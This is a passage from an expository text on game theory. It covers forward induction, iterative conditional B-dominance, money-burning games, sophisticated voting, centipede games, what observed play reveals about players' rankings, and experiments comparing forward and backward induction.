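Repeating Börgers's original test on the whole table would remove In-D and then stop, leaving four pairs of strategies. The test would not remove R in the second round, because L and R lead to the same outcome if Ann stays out.

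Ann's attitude to risk doesn't matter here, because by the third round she is certain of L and compares two sure outcomes.

### One set of utilities for every round

Anyone who knows the players' utilities can use Shimoji and Watson's procedure instead of the ordinal one. Guarino shows that for each player there is a single utility function, consistent with the ranking, for which the two procedures leave the same strategies after every round. He derives this from a result of Gafarov and Salcedo, but we can also prove it with the utilities from Börgers's theorem, where the gaps between utilities shrink quickly towards the top of the ranking.

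Suppose both procedures start a round with the same strategies. If a strategy fails conditional B-dominance at some information set, then, by Pearce's theorem, some mixture strictly dominates it there for any utilities that fit the ranking. The cardinal procedure therefore removes every strategy that the ordinal one removes.

With the special utilities, the procedure that tests for dominance by mixtures removes no more strategies than the ordinal one. If the gaps between utilities are set using the total number of opposing strategies in the game, they are small enough for any smaller set too. Every strategy that passes the ordinal test at an information set is then a best reply there to some belief about the remaining opposing strategies, so no mixture strictly dominates it. The two procedures therefore keep the same strategies in the first round and, by the same argument, in every later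 round.

This makes the ordinal procedure a form of forward induction. If players' strategies survive it, there are utilities and beliefs under which those strategies are strongly rationalizable.

### What the ranking leaves open

In an earlier example, Ann had three moves after entry, and D survived only if the observer didn't know her utilities. With Guarino's payoffs for Bob, the result depends on this strategy.

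| Ann's strategy | Bob picks L | Bob picks R |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| In, then T | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
| In, then M | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| In, then D | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

With only the rankings, the procedure eliminates Out in the first round because Ann prefers D to Out whether Bob plays L or R. Every other strategy survives. Bob prefers L if he expects T or M, and R if he expects D, so both his strategies survive as long as D does. The procedure stops with six pairs of strategies remaining, and the observer can predict only that Ann will enter.

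If the numbers are known utilities, D is also eliminated in the first round. L is then better for Bob against each of Ann's remaining strategies, so R is eliminated in the second round. Against L, T gives Ann 3 and M gives her 0, so only T and L are left.

As in the World Cup bet, the observer can reach this conclusion without exact utilities, knowing only that Ann would give up the middle outcome for an even chance of the best or the worst. The special utilities from the proof, computed here for Bob's two strategies, are in the proportions 0, 3 and 4. They put the middle outcome three-quarters of the way from the worst to the best, so D survives.

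### Burning money

Forward induction has its most surprising consequences when a player can do something wasteful. In *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*, Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992) let one player destroy some of her own payoff before a game begins. In their example, one player (Ann) either keeps her money or burns 2 units in front of the other (Bob), and then both choose at the same time.

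| Ann's strategy | Bob replies L | Bob replies R |
|---|---|---|
| Keep, then T | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Keep, then D | 0, 0 | 1, 5 |
| Burn, then T | 3, 1 | −2, 0 |
| Burn, then D | −2, 0 | −1, 5 |

Bob can reply differently depending on whether he sees her burn the money. The ordinal procedure takes five rounds:

1. Burning and then playing D gives Ann at most −1. Keeping the money and playing D gives her at least 0, so burn-D fails.
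2. If Bob sees Ann burn the money, he must now expect T, so he replies with L.
3. Burning and then playing T therefore guarantees Ann 3. Keep-D gives her at most 1, so it fails.
4. If Ann keeps her money, Bob must now expect T as well, so he again replies with L.
5. Keep-T gives Ann 5 and burn-T gives her 3, so burn-T fails.

Ann gets her favourite outcome without burning money, but only because she could have burned it. Battigalli used a version of this game to explain why he needed degrees of rationality. Burn-T and burn-D have both failed by the end, so Bob needs a reason to still think T more likely than D if Ann did burn the money. Battigalli's reason is that burn-T is a best reply to some belief, while burn-D is a best reply to none. He ranks Ann's strategies from least to most rational as burn-D, keep-D, burn-T and keep-T, and the first three fail here in that order.

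The rounds use more than the ranking of the original four outcomes, though they use no information about attitudes to risk. The third round requires Ann to prefer her favourite outcome minus 2 units to her second favourite with nothing burned. An observer who knew only which of the two outcomes she preferred could not assume this. When outcomes include money, a ranking of them also contains information about how much the player would pay to get one outcome instead of another.

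Suppose Ann prefers one outcome to all the others, and Bob's strategy in it is his only best reply to hers. Ben-Porath and Dekel proved that if Ann can burn any number of sufficiently small units, repeatedly eliminating weakly dominated strategies leads to that outcome with nothing burned. Guarino proved the same result for iterative conditional B-dominance.

Ann may need several possible amounts to burn. In another of Ben-Porath and Dekel's examples, both players get 90 from T and L, 72 from D and R, and 0 otherwise. Suppose Ann can burn only one amount, b. She can guarantee herself 40 by mixing T and D without burning anything, so burn-D fails only if b is at least 32. But burn-T then gives her at most 58, which is not enough to rule out keeping the money and hoping for 72. If only the ranking is assumed, the mixture can't help, so burn-D fails only if b is at least 72.

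Now suppose Ann can burn any multiple of 10. The ordinal procedure begins with a burn of 80, after which D gives her at most −8. She could get at least 0 by keeping the money and playing T, so if she burns 80, Bob must expect T and play L. This guarantees Ann 10. Burning 70 and playing D gives her at most 2, so the procedure eliminates that next. Bob must then reply to a burn of 70 with L too, which guarantees Ann 20. The argument continues in steps of 10 until a burn of 10 guarantees her 80. Keeping the money and playing D gives her at most 72, so the procedure eliminates that as well, and she gets 90 without burning anything.

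This takes nineteen rounds. With known utilities it takes eleven, because the mixture that guarantees 40 already rules out D after a burn of 40. Either way, the prediction requires each player to reason about the other's reasoning to a depth few people could manage.

The result also depends on who can burn money. Suppose Ann has an outside option worth 2, entry leads to the game with payoffs 5 and 1, and Bob can burn 2 units after she enters. If he burned them and played L, he would get at most −1, which is worse than anything he could get without burning. So if Bob burns the money, Ann can infer that he will play R, and her best reply is D. Her only surviving plan that involves entering is to play T if Bob keeps his money and D if he burns it. Bob would burn it, since he would then get 3 instead of at most 1. Ann would get 1 from entering, so she takes the 2. Ben-Porath and Dekel conclude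 that signals about future actions are unreliable when the other player can answer them.

### When removing strategies lets others survive

Under conditional B-dominance, starting with fewer strategies can leave a strategy at the end that would otherwise be eliminated. In the outside-option game, In-D fails in the first round because of Out. Guarino points out that if we delete Out before starting, In-D passes, because it is better than In-T against R.

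Assumptions about beliefs can have a similar effect. Suppose it is transparent in the outside-option game that Ann is certain Bob will play R. If she is rational, she stays out. If she enters anyway, Bob can no longer believe both that she is rational and that she expects R. He can then expect D and play R, as she thought he would, so the extra assumption restores the outcome that forward induction eliminated.

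Battigalli and Catonini trace this to a property of strong belief. Someone who strongly believes that Ann is rational and expects R need not strongly believe that she is rational, because her entry contradicts the combined claim but not the claim that she is rational. They also found an exception in games where players have private information about payoffs. In these games, assumptions that concern only players' initial beliefs about that information never add new paths of play.

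In their example, a sender of type x, y or z chooses between two messages. Without further assumptions, the procedure rules out the second message for type x, then for y and finally for z. Before the last step, the receiver must attribute that message to z, which determines the reply. If the receiver is initially certain that the sender is type z, the procedure rules out the second message for z before y. The receiver must then attribute it to y and plans a different reply. No type sends the second message in either case, but assuming this initial certainty reduces the possible replies to the first message from two to one.

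Learning a player's utilities can also make an opponent's plan harder to predict. Suppose Ann chooses between a front door and a side door, and Bob sees which she uses. At the front she chooses between T, which gives her 3 if Bob plays L and 0 if he plays R, and M, which gives her 0 if he plays L and 3 if he plays R. At the side she chooses between X, which always gives her 1, and Y, which always gives her 0. Bob has one best reply to X and a different one to Y.

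With only the ranking, Y fails and X passes, so Bob must plan his best reply to X. If the numbers are known utilities, tossing a coin between T and M gives Ann an expected utility of 1.5, so X fails in the first round along with Y. No rational plan then uses the side door, and the procedure leaves both of Bob's replies open, so the observer can no longer predict what Bob would do if Ann did use it.

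The order of elimination can matter for the same reason. Guarino shows this with a game in which Ann can stay out and get 3.

| Ann's strategy | Bob picks L | Bob picks C | Bob picks R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| In, then T | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| In, then D | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 0 |

In each round, the standard procedure removes all failing strategies simultaneously. In-T fails in the first round because it gives Ann at most 2, and R fails because L is always better for Bob after entry. In the second round, Bob must expect D after entry, so L fails. In-D also fails because, with R removed, it gives Ann only 1. The procedure ends with Ann staying out and Bob planning C.

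If we remove only R at first, both of Ann's plans for entering become worse than staying out, so they are removed together. No remaining strategy then leads to Bob's information set, so testing there stops and both L and C survive. Guarino describes a third order, in which the first round removes In-T as a plan from the start of the game but still treats T as a possible move after entry. This order leaves only L.

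Ann stays out in all three cases. Chen and Micali (2013) proved in *The order independence of iterated dominance in extensive games* that, with known utilities, different orders of elimination can leave different strategies but always lead to the same outcomes. The result also holds for the ordinal procedure, because with the special utilities described earlier the two tests remove the same strategies from any set. Catonini proved order independence for a related procedure that removes strategies that are never sequential best replies.

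An observer who sees only the path of play can therefore ignore the order, but an experimenter who uses the strategy method can't, because Bob must state a plan even if Ann stays out. In this game, choosing L would be inconsistent with the standard procedure but consistent with the other two.

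## Which rankings does an observed series of choices rule out?

An observer who has seen Ann's moves but doesn't know her ranking can apply the dominance tests in reverse, ruling out each possible ranking under which the strategy she used would fail them.

Suppose Ann enters the outside-option game and plays T. In-T leads to z2 if Bob picks L and z3 if he picks R. Out would have led to z1, and In-D to z4 or z5. The observer can infer the same things about Ann whether the game ended in z2 or z3, because she chose T without knowing Bob's move.

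### What rationality alone requires

If we leave ties aside, Ann could have any of 120 rankings. In-T passes Börgers's test if there is at least one set of Bob's strategies on which nothing weakly dominates it. On the set containing both L and R, Out dominates In-T if z1 is above both z2 and z3, and In-D dominates it if z4 is above z2 and z5 is above z3. In-T therefore passes on this set if Ann's ranking meets two conditions:

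- z2 or z3 is above z1.
- z2 is above z4, or z3 is above z5.

Checking L alone and R alone adds no rankings to those that meet both conditions. For example, if In-T is the best reply to L, then z2 is above both z1 and z4, so the ranking already meets both conditions. Ann's second information set rules out no further rankings, because the only alternative there is In-D, which the second condition covers.

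The first condition fails when z1 is above both z2 and z3, which happens in a third of the 120 rankings, or 40. The second fails when z4 is above z2 and z5 is above z3, which happens in a quarter of them, or 30. Some rankings fail both, and in these the worst outcome must be z2 or z3. If it is z2, then z3 must be below z1 and z5, and z4 can go anywhere above z2, which gives 8 rankings. If it is z3, the same reasoning gives another 8. Ann's moves therefore rule out 40 + 30 − 16 = 54 rankings and leave 66.

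The observer has learned only two either/or statements, and the 66 remaining rankings do not settle the order of any two outcomes. They include every ranking with z2 at the top and every ranking with z3 at the top, so for any two outcomes, some of them rank the first higher and others rank the second higher.

Under 64 of the 66 rankings, In-T is the best choice for someone who is certain of Bob's move. The two exceptions are the ranking z4, z2, z1, z3, z5 (from best to worst) and its mirror image z5, z3, z1, z2, z4. Under the first, D is better than T against L and staying out is better against R, but T can still be best for someone who is unsure of Bob's move. If the utilities, from best to worst, are 10, 9, 5, 4 and 0, T is best whenever Ann gives L a probability between one fifth and four fifths.

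If Ann may also be indifferent between outcomes, 340 of the 541 possible rankings remain. The proportion is higher than before because a strategy that only ties for best still passes.

These counts measure how many rankings the test eliminates, not how likely any ranking is. An observer who already thinks some rankings are unlikely may learn much more or much less from the test than the counts imply.

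### What the observer gains by knowing her belief

If Ann was certain of L, z2 must be her favourite among z1, z2 and z4, which is true in a third of all rankings. If she was certain of R, a third of all rankings are also possible, but they are mostly different ones.

| What the observer assumes about Ann | What her moves then require | Rankings left out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| She is rational | z2 or z3 above z1, and z2 above z4 or z3 above z5 | 66 |
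| She is rational and certain of L | z2 above z1 and z4 | 40 |
| She is rational and certain of R | z3 above z1 and z5 | 40 |

Only 16 rankings appear in both groups of 40. If Ann expected R but an observer assumes she expected L, the observer rules out 24 of the 40 rankings that fit her real belief, possibly including her own. The observer can't detect this mistake from the record, because her moves are the same in both cases.

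Knowing her belief is much less useful if she was unsure. Suppose the observer knows that she thought L and R equally likely, but still doesn't know her utilities. T is then an even gamble between z2 and z3, and D an even gamble between z4 and z5. Her choice rules out the 40 rankings in which z1 is above both z2 and z3. It also rules out the 40 in which the better of z4 and z5 is above the better of z2 and z3, and the worse of z4 and z5 is above the worse of z2 and z3, because D would then offer a better prize than T whether the gamble went well or badly. These groups share 20 rankings, so the observer eliminates 60 of the 120, only six more than by assuming rationality alone.

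A second record of play can help more. Suppose Ann plays the game again, perhaps against someone else, and this time enters and plays D. By symmetry, D also leaves 66 rankings. Every ranking that doesn't have z1 at the top can justify at least one of the two ways of entering, so the two groups together cover 96 rankings, and 66 + 66 − 96 = 36 rankings fit both records. The observer has to assume that her ranking stayed the same, but needs no assumption about what she expected in either game.

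### What forward induction adds

Forward induction can give the observer a reason to think that Ann expected a particular move, but it requires some prior knowledge of her ranking. If Bob has no idea how she ranks the outcomes, her entry could be part of a rational plan to play either T or D, so he can't predict which she will choose. The observer is then left with the same 66 rankings.

Suppose everyone knows that Ann ranks z1 above z4 and z5, perhaps because these are sums of money, but nobody else knows where she puts z2 and z3. This leaves 40 possible rankings. If she is rational and enters, z1 can't be her favourite, which eliminates 24 rankings and leaves 16. In all 40, staying out is better than In-D, so Bob can infer T from her entry without knowing her full ranking.

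Suppose also that Bob prefers z2 to z3, so L is his best reply to T. If Ann foresees that he will pick L, she enters only if she prefers z2 to z1. That leaves 10 rankings, all with z2 above z1. The six it eliminates have z3 above z1 and z1 above z2.

This last step relies on several assumptions:

1. Ann is rational.
2. Bob knows that she ranks z1 above z4 and z5.
3. Bob thinks Ann is rational, and he still thinks so after she enters.
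4. Bob is rational and prefers z2 to z3.
5. Ann is certain that assumptions 2, 3 and 4 are true.

To draw a conclusion about Ann's ranking, the observer needs only the first and last assumptions. The inference is sound even if all the assumptions about Bob are false, as long as Ann believed them. If she didn't believe them, the inference can fail even if they are true.

For example, suppose Ann ranks the outcomes z3, z1, z2, z4, z5 from best to worst, and R is Bob's best reply to D. She thinks Bob will take her entry for a mistake, expect D, and pick R, so she enters and plays T, hoping for z3. If Bob in fact reasons by forward induction, he expects T and picks L. The game then ends in z2, which Ann likes less than z1, the outcome of staying out. But the observer sees the path that forward induction predicts and wrongly concludes that she prefers z2 to z1.

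If Bob had picked R, the observer could at least have concluded that either Bob didn't expect T or one of the other assumptions about him was wrong, because R is a poor reply to T for someone who prefers z2 to z3. Ann might still have been sure that he would pick L.

The inference can fail even if Ann thinks R is unlikely. If z3, z1 and z2 have utilities 100, 2 and 1, and Ann assigns probability q to R, then the expected utility of In-T is (1 − q) × 1 + q × 100 = 1 + 99q, which is more than 2 when q exceeds 1/99. A probability just over 1 per cent is therefore enough to make her enter, although she prefers z1 to z2. If the utility of z3 were larger, an even smaller probability would be enough. An observer who assumes only a ranking can't put any limit on that utility, so they can conclude that Ann ranks z2 above z1 only if she is completely certain of L.

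A limit on how much she likes to gamble would strengthen the inference. If the observer knew that she valued z1 at least as much as an even chance of z2 or z3, the observer could conclude that she would enter for the sake of z3 only if she gave R a probability of at least one half.

### A vote for the second-best option

In elections, observers often know or guess what the participants expected of each other. Suppose three voters choose among a, b and c by voting on two options at a time.

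| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Voters 1, 2 and 3 first choose between a and b, then between the winner and c. In each round they vote openly in that order, and the majority wins. They know each other's rankings.

We can work out what the voters will do by backward induction, reasoning from the last round to the first. If a wins the first round, voters 2 and 3 will choose c over a. If b wins, voters 1 and 2 will choose b over c. So although the first round is a vote between a and b, it decides whether the final outcome is c or b.

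Voter 1 likes a best and c least. If she votes for a, voter 3 will do the same, because he wants c to win in the end. Then a will win the first round and lose to c in the second. If she votes for b, voter 2 will join her, and b will win both rounds. She therefore votes for b, although she prefers a.

An observer who took her votes at face value would infer from the first that she prefers b to a, and from the second that she prefers b to c. Only two of the six strict rankings fit both preferences, b-a-c and b-c-a, and neither is her true ranking.

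An observer who takes her expectations into account sees that both votes were choices between b and c. The observer can infer that she ranks b above c, which leaves three possible rankings, a-b-c, b-a-c and b-c-a. Her true ranking is now among the candidates, but the observer still can't tell where she ranks a, because neither vote gave her a chance of getting it.

If the observer assumes only that she is rational, her votes don't rule out any ranking. She might have believed that the other two would vote for b in both rounds whatever she did. Her votes would then have made no difference, so any ranking would be consistent with them. The observer can learn about her ranking from this election only by also assuming that she knew her vote would matter and could see what would follow from it.

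Robin Farquharson analysed this kind of foresight in a 1969 book and called it sophisticated voting. Guarino connects sophisticated voting to forward induction. When an odd number of people, none of them indifferent, vote one after another by majority rule on two options at a time, iterative conditional B-dominance always leads to the same outcome as backward induction. The result uses only the voters' rankings.

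### What the path of play hides

In longer games, several strategies often fit the observed path, and a ranking survives if at least one of them passes the test.

The centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, is a standard example. Two players take turns to stop or continue, and the game ends when someone stops. In a version with four turns where Ann moves first, the outcome is z1 if she stops at the first turn, z2 if Bob stops at the second, z3 if Ann stops at the third, z4 if Bob stops at the fourth, and z5 if nobody stops.

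Suppose Ann continues and Bob then stops. The observer doesn't know whether Ann would have stopped at her second turn. Continuing once is irrational only if z1 is her favourite outcome, because with any other ranking, some expectation about Bob would justify it. The path therefore eliminates only 24 of her 120 possible strict rankings. If she had written down a complete plan before the game, the observer could have eliminated more.

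| What the observer knows about Ann | What it requires | Rankings left out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| She continued at her first turn | Some outcome above z1 | 96 |
| She also planned to stop at her second turn | z2 or z3 above z1, and z3 above z4 or z5 | 58 |
| She also planned to continue at her second turn | z2, z4 or z5 above z1, and z4 or z5 above z3 | 64 |

Experimenters collect such plans with the strategy method, which Reinhard Selten pioneered in 1967. They use it in two forms. In the reduced strategy method, subjects choose among plans that can lead to different outcomes, so Ann would choose among stopping at her first turn, stopping at her second and never stopping. In the full strategy method, she would also state what she would do at her second turn even if she planned to stop at her first.

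The full and reduced methods can give different results in the outside-option game. If Ann stays out, her choice rules out rankings in which In-T or In-D would have been better than staying out against both of Bob's moves. There are 40 + 40 − 24 = 56 of these, so 64 remain. The reduced method rules out no others, because it has only one plan that involves staying out. With the full method, Ann also has to say what she would have done after entering. If she says T, the observer can rule out another 14 rankings in which D would have been better than T against both L and R, leaving 50.

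But she has no incentive to think carefully about her answer, since she has already decided to stay out and the experimenter will never put her answer into effect. Siniscalchi (2022), however, offers a theoretical defence of rewarding people for sticking to the plans they report.

### Do people state the plans they would follow?

An observer who uses stated plans has to assume that people would follow them when playing turn by turn. A 2011 survey by Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness covered 29 comparisons between the strategy method and ordinary play. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference, and nine gave mixed results.

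Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, looked for the cause of such differences. Each subject played six centipede games turn by turn, with the reduced strategy method, and with the full strategy method. In all six games, subjects stopped later with the reduced method than with the other two. The full method matched turn-by-turn play much better, with no significant difference in five of the six games.

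Standard game theory can't explain this, because the three procedures offer the same outcomes and should lead to the same equilibria. Hu and colleagues explain it with a model in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. The least sophisticated players choose at random among the options currently available to them, and everyone else tries to respond well to less sophisticated opponents.

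In the four-turn game above, a player who chooses at random on each turn stops at the first opportunity half the time. With the reduced method, the same player picks one of three plans at random, and only one involves stopping at the first opportunity, so the probability of an early stop falls to one third. More sophisticated players who expect their opponents to continue for longer then have a reason to do the same.

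If this explanation is right, the procedure changes what people expect of each other but not their rankings. An observer who assumes only rationality can handle this change, because the test already allows for any belief. But an observer who also assumes particular beliefs may go wrong, because beliefs that fit ordinary play may be false under the reduced method, and a false belief can eliminate the true ranking, as it did in the outside-option game. The model also attributes some choices to chance, and those choices need not be justified by any ranking.

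Stated plans have also proved useful in problems where one person makes a series of decisions alone. Kagan, Leider and Sahin (2025), in *Sequential Decision Making*, tried to identify the rules that people follow in such problems, which is often difficult because different rules can lead to the same choices. One task in an earlier version, *Dynamic Decision-making in Operations Management* (2021), was to search for an apartment. Subjects paid for each visit and could stop at any time and take the best apartment they had seen.

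Someone who always stops at a value of 70 and someone who follows the optimal rule may well make the same decisions for a particular series of apartments. The experimenters therefore asked each subject for the lowest value they would accept at each stage. Someone with a fixed target gives the same number every time, while the optimal threshold changes as the search goes on. One subject reported choosing "69 or 70 every time" because those numbers were in the middle of the range.

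In *Sequential Decision Making*, eliciting conditional plans raised the proportion of subjects whose rule could be uniquely identified by up to a third compared with standard methods. Some of the gain may have come from the statistical analysis, because the experimenters also replaced a count of matching choices with a maximum-likelihood estimate of how closely each subject followed each rule. The form of the question also affected the answers, as subjects who chose from a menu tended to follow different rules from those who typed in a threshold.

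In these experiments, the experimenters set the value of every outcome, so the results identified subjects' decision rules rather than their preferences. In search and stopping problems, subjects responded less to the time left and the current state of the problem than they did in other sequential tasks, and they were often more willing to accept an offer than the optimal rule prescribes. An observer who tried to infer their ranking by assuming they followed the optimal rule would have attributed some of these habits to their preferences.

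### Allowing for mistakes

A single mistaken choice can lead a dominance test to rule out the true ranking. If z1 is Ann's favourite outcome and she enters by accident, the observer eliminates her true ranking and cannot recover it. Psychologists and economists often avoid this problem by assuming that choices are partly random, but this requires cardinal utilities.

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, used a model of this kind to study how people judge each other's tastes. Each option is a bundle of items, such as sweets, and its utility U is the sum of the utilities of the items. The probability that someone chooses option j is

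exp(U_j) / (exp(U_1) + exp(U_2) + … + exp(U_n)),

so better options are more likely but no option is impossible. The observer starts with a probability for each possible set of utilities and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after seeing a choice.

In one example, a person picks sweet X when A and B are also available. Each sweet has a utility of 1 or 2, with prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The probability that X is at least as good as the other two is about 62 per cent before the choice and 77 per cent afterwards. The model leaves a 23 per cent chance that the person likes A or B better and picked X anyway, whereas an ordinal observer who assumed rationality would be certain that X is at least as good as both.

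The model can measure how strongly a choice suggests a preference. Choosing X over four other single sweets is strong evidence that someone likes X, while choosing a bag with X and three other sweets over a bag with only one sweet is weak evidence, because almost anyone would take the larger bag. Jern and colleagues asked 85 students to order 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a preference for X. For sweets, the students' average order had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the model's. For choices among sets of electric shocks, where the students judged which shock the person could best tolerate, the correlation was 0.90 or 0.93, depending on how the model compared preferences. In another experiment, Jern and colleagues found that people don't expect others to maximise utility perfectly.

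The close match shows that the model describes how people draw conclusions about others. The students judged hypothetical choices, so there were no real preferences against which to check whether their conclusions were correct. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of inference in a theory of how people decide whom to learn from.

To apply such a model to Ann, the observer would need a probability distribution over her utilities and assumptions about how often she makes mistakes and what she expects Bob to do. Her entry followed by T would then make some of the 120 rankings more probable and others less so, but would eliminate none.

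## Can play show whether people reason by forward induction?

If Ann is certain that Bob reasons by forward induction, an observer can infer more about her ranking from her entry than by assuming only that she is rational. It therefore matters whether people reason this way. The main alternative is backward induction, in which players expect rational play from now on whatever has happened before, and many records of play are consistent with both.

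### Two readings of a surprising move

In *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning*, Perea (2010) explains that a player who reasons by backward induction takes the opponent's earlier moves as given and thinks only about what the opponent will do now and later, while a player who reasons by forward induction looks for the reasons behind the earlier moves.

Perea's example works like the game used earlier to show that the order of elimination can matter. Ann gets 3 by staying out. She can do better only if she enters and plays D and Bob picks R, which is always his worst choice. Bob's best reply to T is L, and his best reply to D is C.

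Ann shouldn't expect Bob to choose R, so she should stay out. Suppose she enters anyway. If Bob reasons by backward induction, he assumes that she now expects him to choose sensibly. T is better for her than D against both L and C, so he expects T and picks L. If he reasons by forward induction, he concludes that she gave up 3 in the hope of R and will play D, so he picks C.

On the first reading, Ann made a mistake by entering but will choose well from now on. On the second, she is rational but wrong about Bob. A sensible Ann stays out in either case, so Bob never has to choose, and the path of play doesn't show how he would have reasoned.

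### Reny's centipede game

Philip Reny published a well-known example of the same problem in 1992. It is the four-turn centipede game described earlier, with numbers that represent only the players' rankings.

| How the game ends | Outcome | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at turn 1 | z1 | 3 | 0 |
| Bob stops at turn 2 | z2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ann stops at turn 3 | z3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at turn 4 | z4 | 0 | 3 |
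| Nobody stops | z5 | 4 | 0 |

Backward induction starts at turn 4, where Bob would stop to get 3 instead of 0. Ann would therefore stop at turn 3 to get 2 instead of 0. Bob would then stop at turn 2 to get 2 instead of 1, so Ann stops at turn 1 to get 3 instead of 1.

The elimination procedure for forward induction takes two rounds. The first eliminates Ann's plan to continue once and then stop, because it gives her at most 2 and she could have had 3. It also eliminates Bob's plan never to stop, because he does better by stopping at turn 4. In the second round, Ann's only remaining plan that reaches Bob is never to stop. His best reply is to continue at turn 2 and stop at turn 4, which gives him 3, so his plan to stop at turn 2 is eliminated. Ann's plan never to stop is also eliminated in this round, because she can no longer reach z5 and would get at most 1.

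Ann therefore stops at once under both kinds of reasoning, but Bob's plans differ. If she continued, he would stop under backward induction but continue under forward induction. In the second case, he would infer that she is hoping he will fail to stop at turn 4, because z5 is the only outcome she could have wanted more than her 3. He would then expect her to continue at turn 3 and let him reach his favourite outcome.

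### Battigalli's theorem

Battigalli proved in 1997 that strong rationalizability leads to the backward-induction outcome in any game of perfect information without relevant ties. Perfect information means that players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. A tie between two outcomes is relevant if the player who is indifferent between them moves at the last point from which play could still reach either. In Reny's game, Bob is indifferent between z1 and z5, but this tie isn't relevant because Ann makes the move that separates them.

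Battigalli's theorem applies when utilities are known, although he remarked that attitudes to risk shouldn't matter in these games. Guarino proved the ordinal version, in which iterative conditional B-dominance leaves only the backward-induction outcome.

The proof uses the absence of relevant ties. Suppose Ann changes her strategy while Bob keeps his. If the outcome changes, the two paths must separate at one of her own moves, so she can't be indifferent between the two outcomes. If she is indifferent, then, the outcome must be the same, and Bob is indifferent too. Leslie Marx and Jeroen Swinkels showed in 1997 that in games with this property, eliminating weakly dominated strategies in any order leads to the same outcome. In games of perfect information, that is the backward-induction outcome. Guarino showed that without relevant ties, a strategy fails conditional B-dominance exactly when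 another strategy weakly dominates it, so his procedure is one of the orders that Marx and Swinkels covered.

By the theorem, any given rankings lead to the same path of play under both kinds of reasoning. An observer who sees only the path can therefore infer the same things about the rankings whichever kind the players used, but can't tell which kind it was.

An experimenter who asks Bob for a complete plan doesn't have this convenience. Suppose the experimenter knows Ann's ranking in Reny's game, but all they know about Bob is that he prefers z4 to z5.

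| Bob's plan if Ann continues | What it implies if he reasons by backward induction | What it implies if he reasons by forward induction |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at turn 2 | z2 is at least as good as z3 | z2 is at least as good as z4 |
| Continue, then stop at turn 4 | z3 is at least as good as z2 | z4 is at least as good as z2 |

Bob likes z4 best, then z2, then z3. If he reasons by backward induction, he plans to stop at turn 2, and an experimenter who assumes forward induction wrongly concludes that he likes z2 at least as much as z4. If he reasons by forward induction, he plans to continue, and an experimenter who assumes backward induction wrongly concludes that he likes z3 at least as much as z2.

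The two kinds of reasoning conflict here because Ann moves again after her surprising move. Dufwenberg and Van Essen (2016), in *King of the Hill*, tested backward induction in games that avoid this problem. Each player moves only once, so a player who makes a surprising move has no later moves for others to predict from it.

### Where the path can count as evidence

Chen and Micali showed that, in games with relevant ties, forward induction can exclude some outcomes that backward induction allows. The theorem also does not cover games with simultaneous moves, including the outside-option game.

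With the rankings used earlier for that game, forward induction predicts that Ann enters and plays T and that Bob picks L. Backward induction also allows Ann to stay out, because Ann playing D and Bob picking R would be sensible after entry too.

If Ann stays out, or if Bob picks R after she enters, that is evidence against forward induction. Entry followed by T and L is weaker evidence for it, because backward induction allows that path too. An experimenter who wants stronger evidence has to show that the outside option changes what people do after entry, and that it does so because Bob considers what Ann gave up.

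### A first-mover effect

The second stage of the outside-option game is a battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but disagree about how. In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) let one player choose between playing this game and taking a certain payoff. The option changed how people played, but they found only limited support for forward induction. Some of the change occurred because only one player had the option, which made one outcome stand out and helped the players coordinate on it.

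The order of moves can also have this effect. People tend to coordinate on the outcome that the first mover prefers, even when the other player can't see the first move and the game is equivalent to one with simultaneous choices. If Bob picks L simply because Ann went first, his choice matches the forward induction prediction even though he hasn't thought about the payoff she gave up. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller examined the same rival explanation in a 2005 experiment on burning money and called it a "(pseudo) first-mover advantage".

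The effect can also work against forward induction. In 2007, Brandts, Cabrales and Charness published an experiment about firms that invest in capacity to keep competitors out of a market. Forward induction affected most participants' choices, but the outcome it predicts did not appear because people thought moving first was an advantage.

Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016), in *Forward induction*, tried to separate the two explanations by asking people to report their thinking in detail as they played a battle of the sexes with an outside option. Many participants explained forward induction very well, and these accounts were more strongly associated with the predicted choices than accounts based on moving first. A small fraction of participants understood forward induction but weren't confident that others would.

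This is some of the best evidence that people can reason by forward induction, since it doesn't depend on choices alone. But having to explain themselves may have led participants to think harder than usual. An observer could also misread the preferences of the participants who lacked confidence in others, because such a person may stay out even though she prefers the outcome she could have reached by entering.

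### Fairness in a bargaining game

In *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction*, Balkenborg and Nagel (2015) reported much less favourable results from 154 University of Bonn students, who played in 13 sessions in 1989 and 1990. In each of 50 rounds, the computer paired players and chose at random between two games. In one, the players simultaneously proposed either an equal or an unequal split of 12 points, and got nothing if their proposals differed. In the other, the first player could take an outside option instead.

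| What happens | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|
| First player takes the outside option | 7 | 4 |
| Both propose the unequal split | 9 | 3 |
| Both propose the equal split | 6 | 6 |
| The proposals differ | 0 | 0 |

A first player who gives up the outside option of 7 points to enter the game shouldn't then propose the equal split, which yields at most 6. By forward induction, the second player should expect the unequal split and agree to it, so the first player should enter. But without the outside option, the equal split is the obvious choice. If both players also expect it after entry, then by backward induction the first player should take the 7 points.

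First players took the outside option in 88 per cent of cases. The outcome that forward induction predicts occurred in less than 2 per cent. In the few games where the first player declined the outside option, play still differed from play in games that had no such option.

| Choice or outcome | After the first player gave up the outside option | In the game without the option |
|---|---|---|
| First player proposed the unequal split | 57% | 11% |
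| Second player proposed the unequal split | 18% | 4% |
| Both proposed the unequal split | 13% | 1% |
| Both proposed the equal split | 38% | 86% |
| The proposals differed | 49% | 14% |

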